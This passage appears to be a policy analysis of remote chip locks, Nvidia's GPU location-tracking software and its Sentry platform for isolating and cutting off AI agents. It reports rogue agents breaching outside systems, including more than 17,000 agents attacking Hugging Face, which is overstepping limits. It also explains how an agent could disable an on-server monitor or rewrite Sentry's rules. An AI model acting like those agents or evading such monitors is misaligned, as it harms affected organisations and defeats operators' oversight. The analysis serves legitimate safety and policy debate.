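On competitiveness, CNAS suggested in 2024 that locks might let Washington loosen its blanket bans. A buyer excluded by a ban would then choose between a locked chip and no chip. Buyers in allied countries can already get unlocked chips, so they would only lose by the change. CNAS's argument also gives American customers no reason to want the lock.

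Supporters can point to proposed security safeguards, such as circuits that store no secret, licences that need several signatures and designs that rival states can inspect. These address much of Reber's objection to single-point controls, but somebody could still attack the licence service.

The claim that any such control is a backdoor depends partly on how "backdoor" is defined. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, defines it as hidden, undocumented access to a system. It argues that location checks are not backdoors, because the software would be transparent and the chip's owner would control it. A disclosed lock isn't a backdoor by this definition either, but the owner would not control it. Supporters of locks need to defend that openly, because the fund's argument for location checks doesn't cover it.

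Castro's point about foreign power needs a political answer, such as letting each country hold the key for its own chips. The American proposals Castro was attacking included no such arrangement.

### Other chip companies

AMD and Intel, like Nvidia, belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act. A member could share that position on tracking but take a different view of emergency locks.

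Intel has faced a similar accusation from China. In October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group, alleged that Intel's processors contained a backdoor and called for a security review of its products. Intel replied that it puts product safety and quality first. Any American chipmaker that agreed to a lock would therefore probably face the same problem as Nvidia in reassuring Beijing.

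Google's incentives differ from Nvidia's, because a lock on Google's accelerators would mostly restrict Google rather than its customers. As Google sells more of them to other companies, its position will become more like Nvidia's.

### Software that watches GPUs

In the post, Reber supports open software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching, as long as the user knows about it and agrees. The optional fleet software that Nvidia announced in December 2025 fits this description. It tracks GPUs' power use, temperature, memory traffic and errors across many data centres, and can show whether their software is configured consistently. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's existing diagnostic tool worked locally and had no central display.

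Attention focused on the location feature. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features. The Decoder explains that the location check uses the GPU's confidential computing functions.

heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reports that Nvidia had demonstrated location tracking behind closed doors but would not confirm it directly when asked. The company spoke of monitoring the "health and inventory" of a fleet. heise adds that resellers in Asia are said to remove physical trackers from shipments, which would be pointless if the chips' own software could report their location.

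Nvidia repeated in its announcement that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors, and added that they have no "hardware tracking technology". That last denial doesn't rule out tracking by software, which can estimate a GPU's location without any tracking circuit. Nvidia has also open-sourced the program that customers install, now part of Fleet Intelligence, so that they can audit it.

The timing was awkward again because, in the same week, President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China, and The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported doubts about whether Beijing would let companies buy it. Software experts thought Nvidia could verify locations without weakening its chips' security.

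In an emergency halt, the service would be useful as an inventory. It could help an authorizer identify which data centres have which chips and whom to call, but somebody else would have to stop the chips.

### How Sentry cuts off an agent

Nvidia's other product, the Open Agent Safety Platform, responds directly to the rogue AI incidents of 2026. Introduced on 28 September, it combines OpenShell, a program that confines agents, with Sentry, which monitors them from separate hardware. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, reports the company's reasoning that agents can too easily get around safeguards built into applications. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (2026), a company technical post, compares this approach to that of web browsers, which became safer when they isolated each web page instead of trusting its code.

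An agent's model and the program that carries out its instructions often run on different machines. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026) describes how the system uses that separation:

1. The agent's program runs in an isolated environment on a Vera processor, an ordinary CPU made by Nvidia. OpenShell controls which files, networks and tools it can use, and by default permits none.
2. Every message between the program and the model passes through a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic. No other path to the model exists.
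3. Software on the BlueField-4 decrypts the messages and compares each request with rules that the operator has set. Specialised AI models can also look for signs that the agent's behaviour is changing.
4. The BlueField-4 inspects the memory in which the agent's program runs, to check that the program is still the approved one.
5. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can cut it off within milliseconds. It keeps a record on the BlueField-4 that is designed to reveal tampering.

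Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, so an agent with administrator access to the server Sentry monitors would still have to break into the BlueField-4 to disable it. The same access would let the agent disable a monitor running on the server itself. But if the agent took control of the system staff use to set Sentry's rules, it might be able to rewrite them.

When Sentry cuts off an agent, the accelerator keeps running and can go on serving the same model to everyone else. Headline writers had some reason to call Sentry a kill switch, since it is a hardware product from the leading maker of AI chips and stops rogue agents almost instantly. Lacsina, whose headline uses the term, describes Sentry in the article as a safety net rather than a universal "off switch".

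| | Fleet Intelligence | Sentry | Proposed chip lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the server that houses the GPU | On a separate BlueField-4 | On the accelerator |
| Who controls it | The customer, though Nvidia now requires some customers to use it | The operator, who sets the rules | The authorizer |
| What it can do | Report a GPU's condition and rough location | Cut an agent off from its model, tools and data | Stop or slow the accelerator |
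| If the owner won't cooperate | The owner can leave it out | The owner can leave it out or change the rules | It still works, unless the owner defeats the lock |

Sentry is the better tool for many incidents because it stops little besides its target. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 agents attacking its systems. An automatic monitor might have judged and stopped them individually, which no human team could have done.

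ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president for enterprise AI, said the platform could have stopped the breach if AI labs had been using it early on to evaluate their models. This is plausible because the agents had to reach outside systems that a strict list of permitted connections would have excluded. But OpenAI's staff had let the run continue after an alert in June, and OpenAI would also have controlled Sentry. The response time in milliseconds is counted only from when the system recognises a problem and has permission to act.

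Sentry cannot act on a copy of a model running on hardware without it. It also requires the BlueField-4, which older data centres would have to buy and install. OpenShell can run on other companies' processors, including Intel's, so the more than 100 organisations working with the platform at launch may not all have been running Sentry.

### Whether Nvidia has changed its position

Nvidia has been consistent on the main point, since neither product lets the company or a government switch off a customer's GPU. Sentry also fits Reber's description of good security fairly well, because it is public and optional and adds a second layer of protection to OpenShell.

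Sentry fits less well with the claim that single-point controls are always a bad idea. The BlueField-4 sits on the only path between an agent and its model, so a faulty rule or a malicious update could cut off every agent behind it. Nvidia's software has had serious flaws before. In *Nvidia built the AI factory*, Kerravala (2026) describes one, disclosed by the security company Wiz in 2025, that let programs escape from the containers meant to isolate them. Kerravala considers such a flaw a risk to the whole industry because so many AI systems use Nvidia's code. Nvidia presumably thinks Sentry's benefits outweigh this risk, and supporters of chip locks defend their proposals in the same way.

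Nvidia has also made exceptions to the principle that users should control their own hardware, including its mining limiter, licence checks on virtual GPUs and a new rule that some foreign cloud companies must use Fleet Intelligence. Each shows that Nvidia will restrict or monitor its customers when it has a strong enough reason, though none is a remote kill switch.

Unlike a halt, the two products also suit Nvidia commercially. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, notes that using AI to monitor AI increases demand for chips, and that the company has resisted calls to slow AI development. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls rogue agents an engineering problem. He thinks individual companies should make sure their own models are safe, but an emergency lock is for cases where a company has failed to do that.

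Nvidia justifies Sentry by arguing that a monitor must be out of reach of whatever it monitors. The same reasoning supports putting a chip lock out of reach of the data centre's owner, because an AI system may have captured the owner's controls. Sentry might provide part of an emergency stop. If a law required data centres to install it and let a public authority add rules, that authority could block requests to a dangerous model while every GPU stayed on. Sentry would not cover models on other hardware and would not necessarily stop a training run. Owners would probably object to this requirement almost as strongly as to a lock on the chip.
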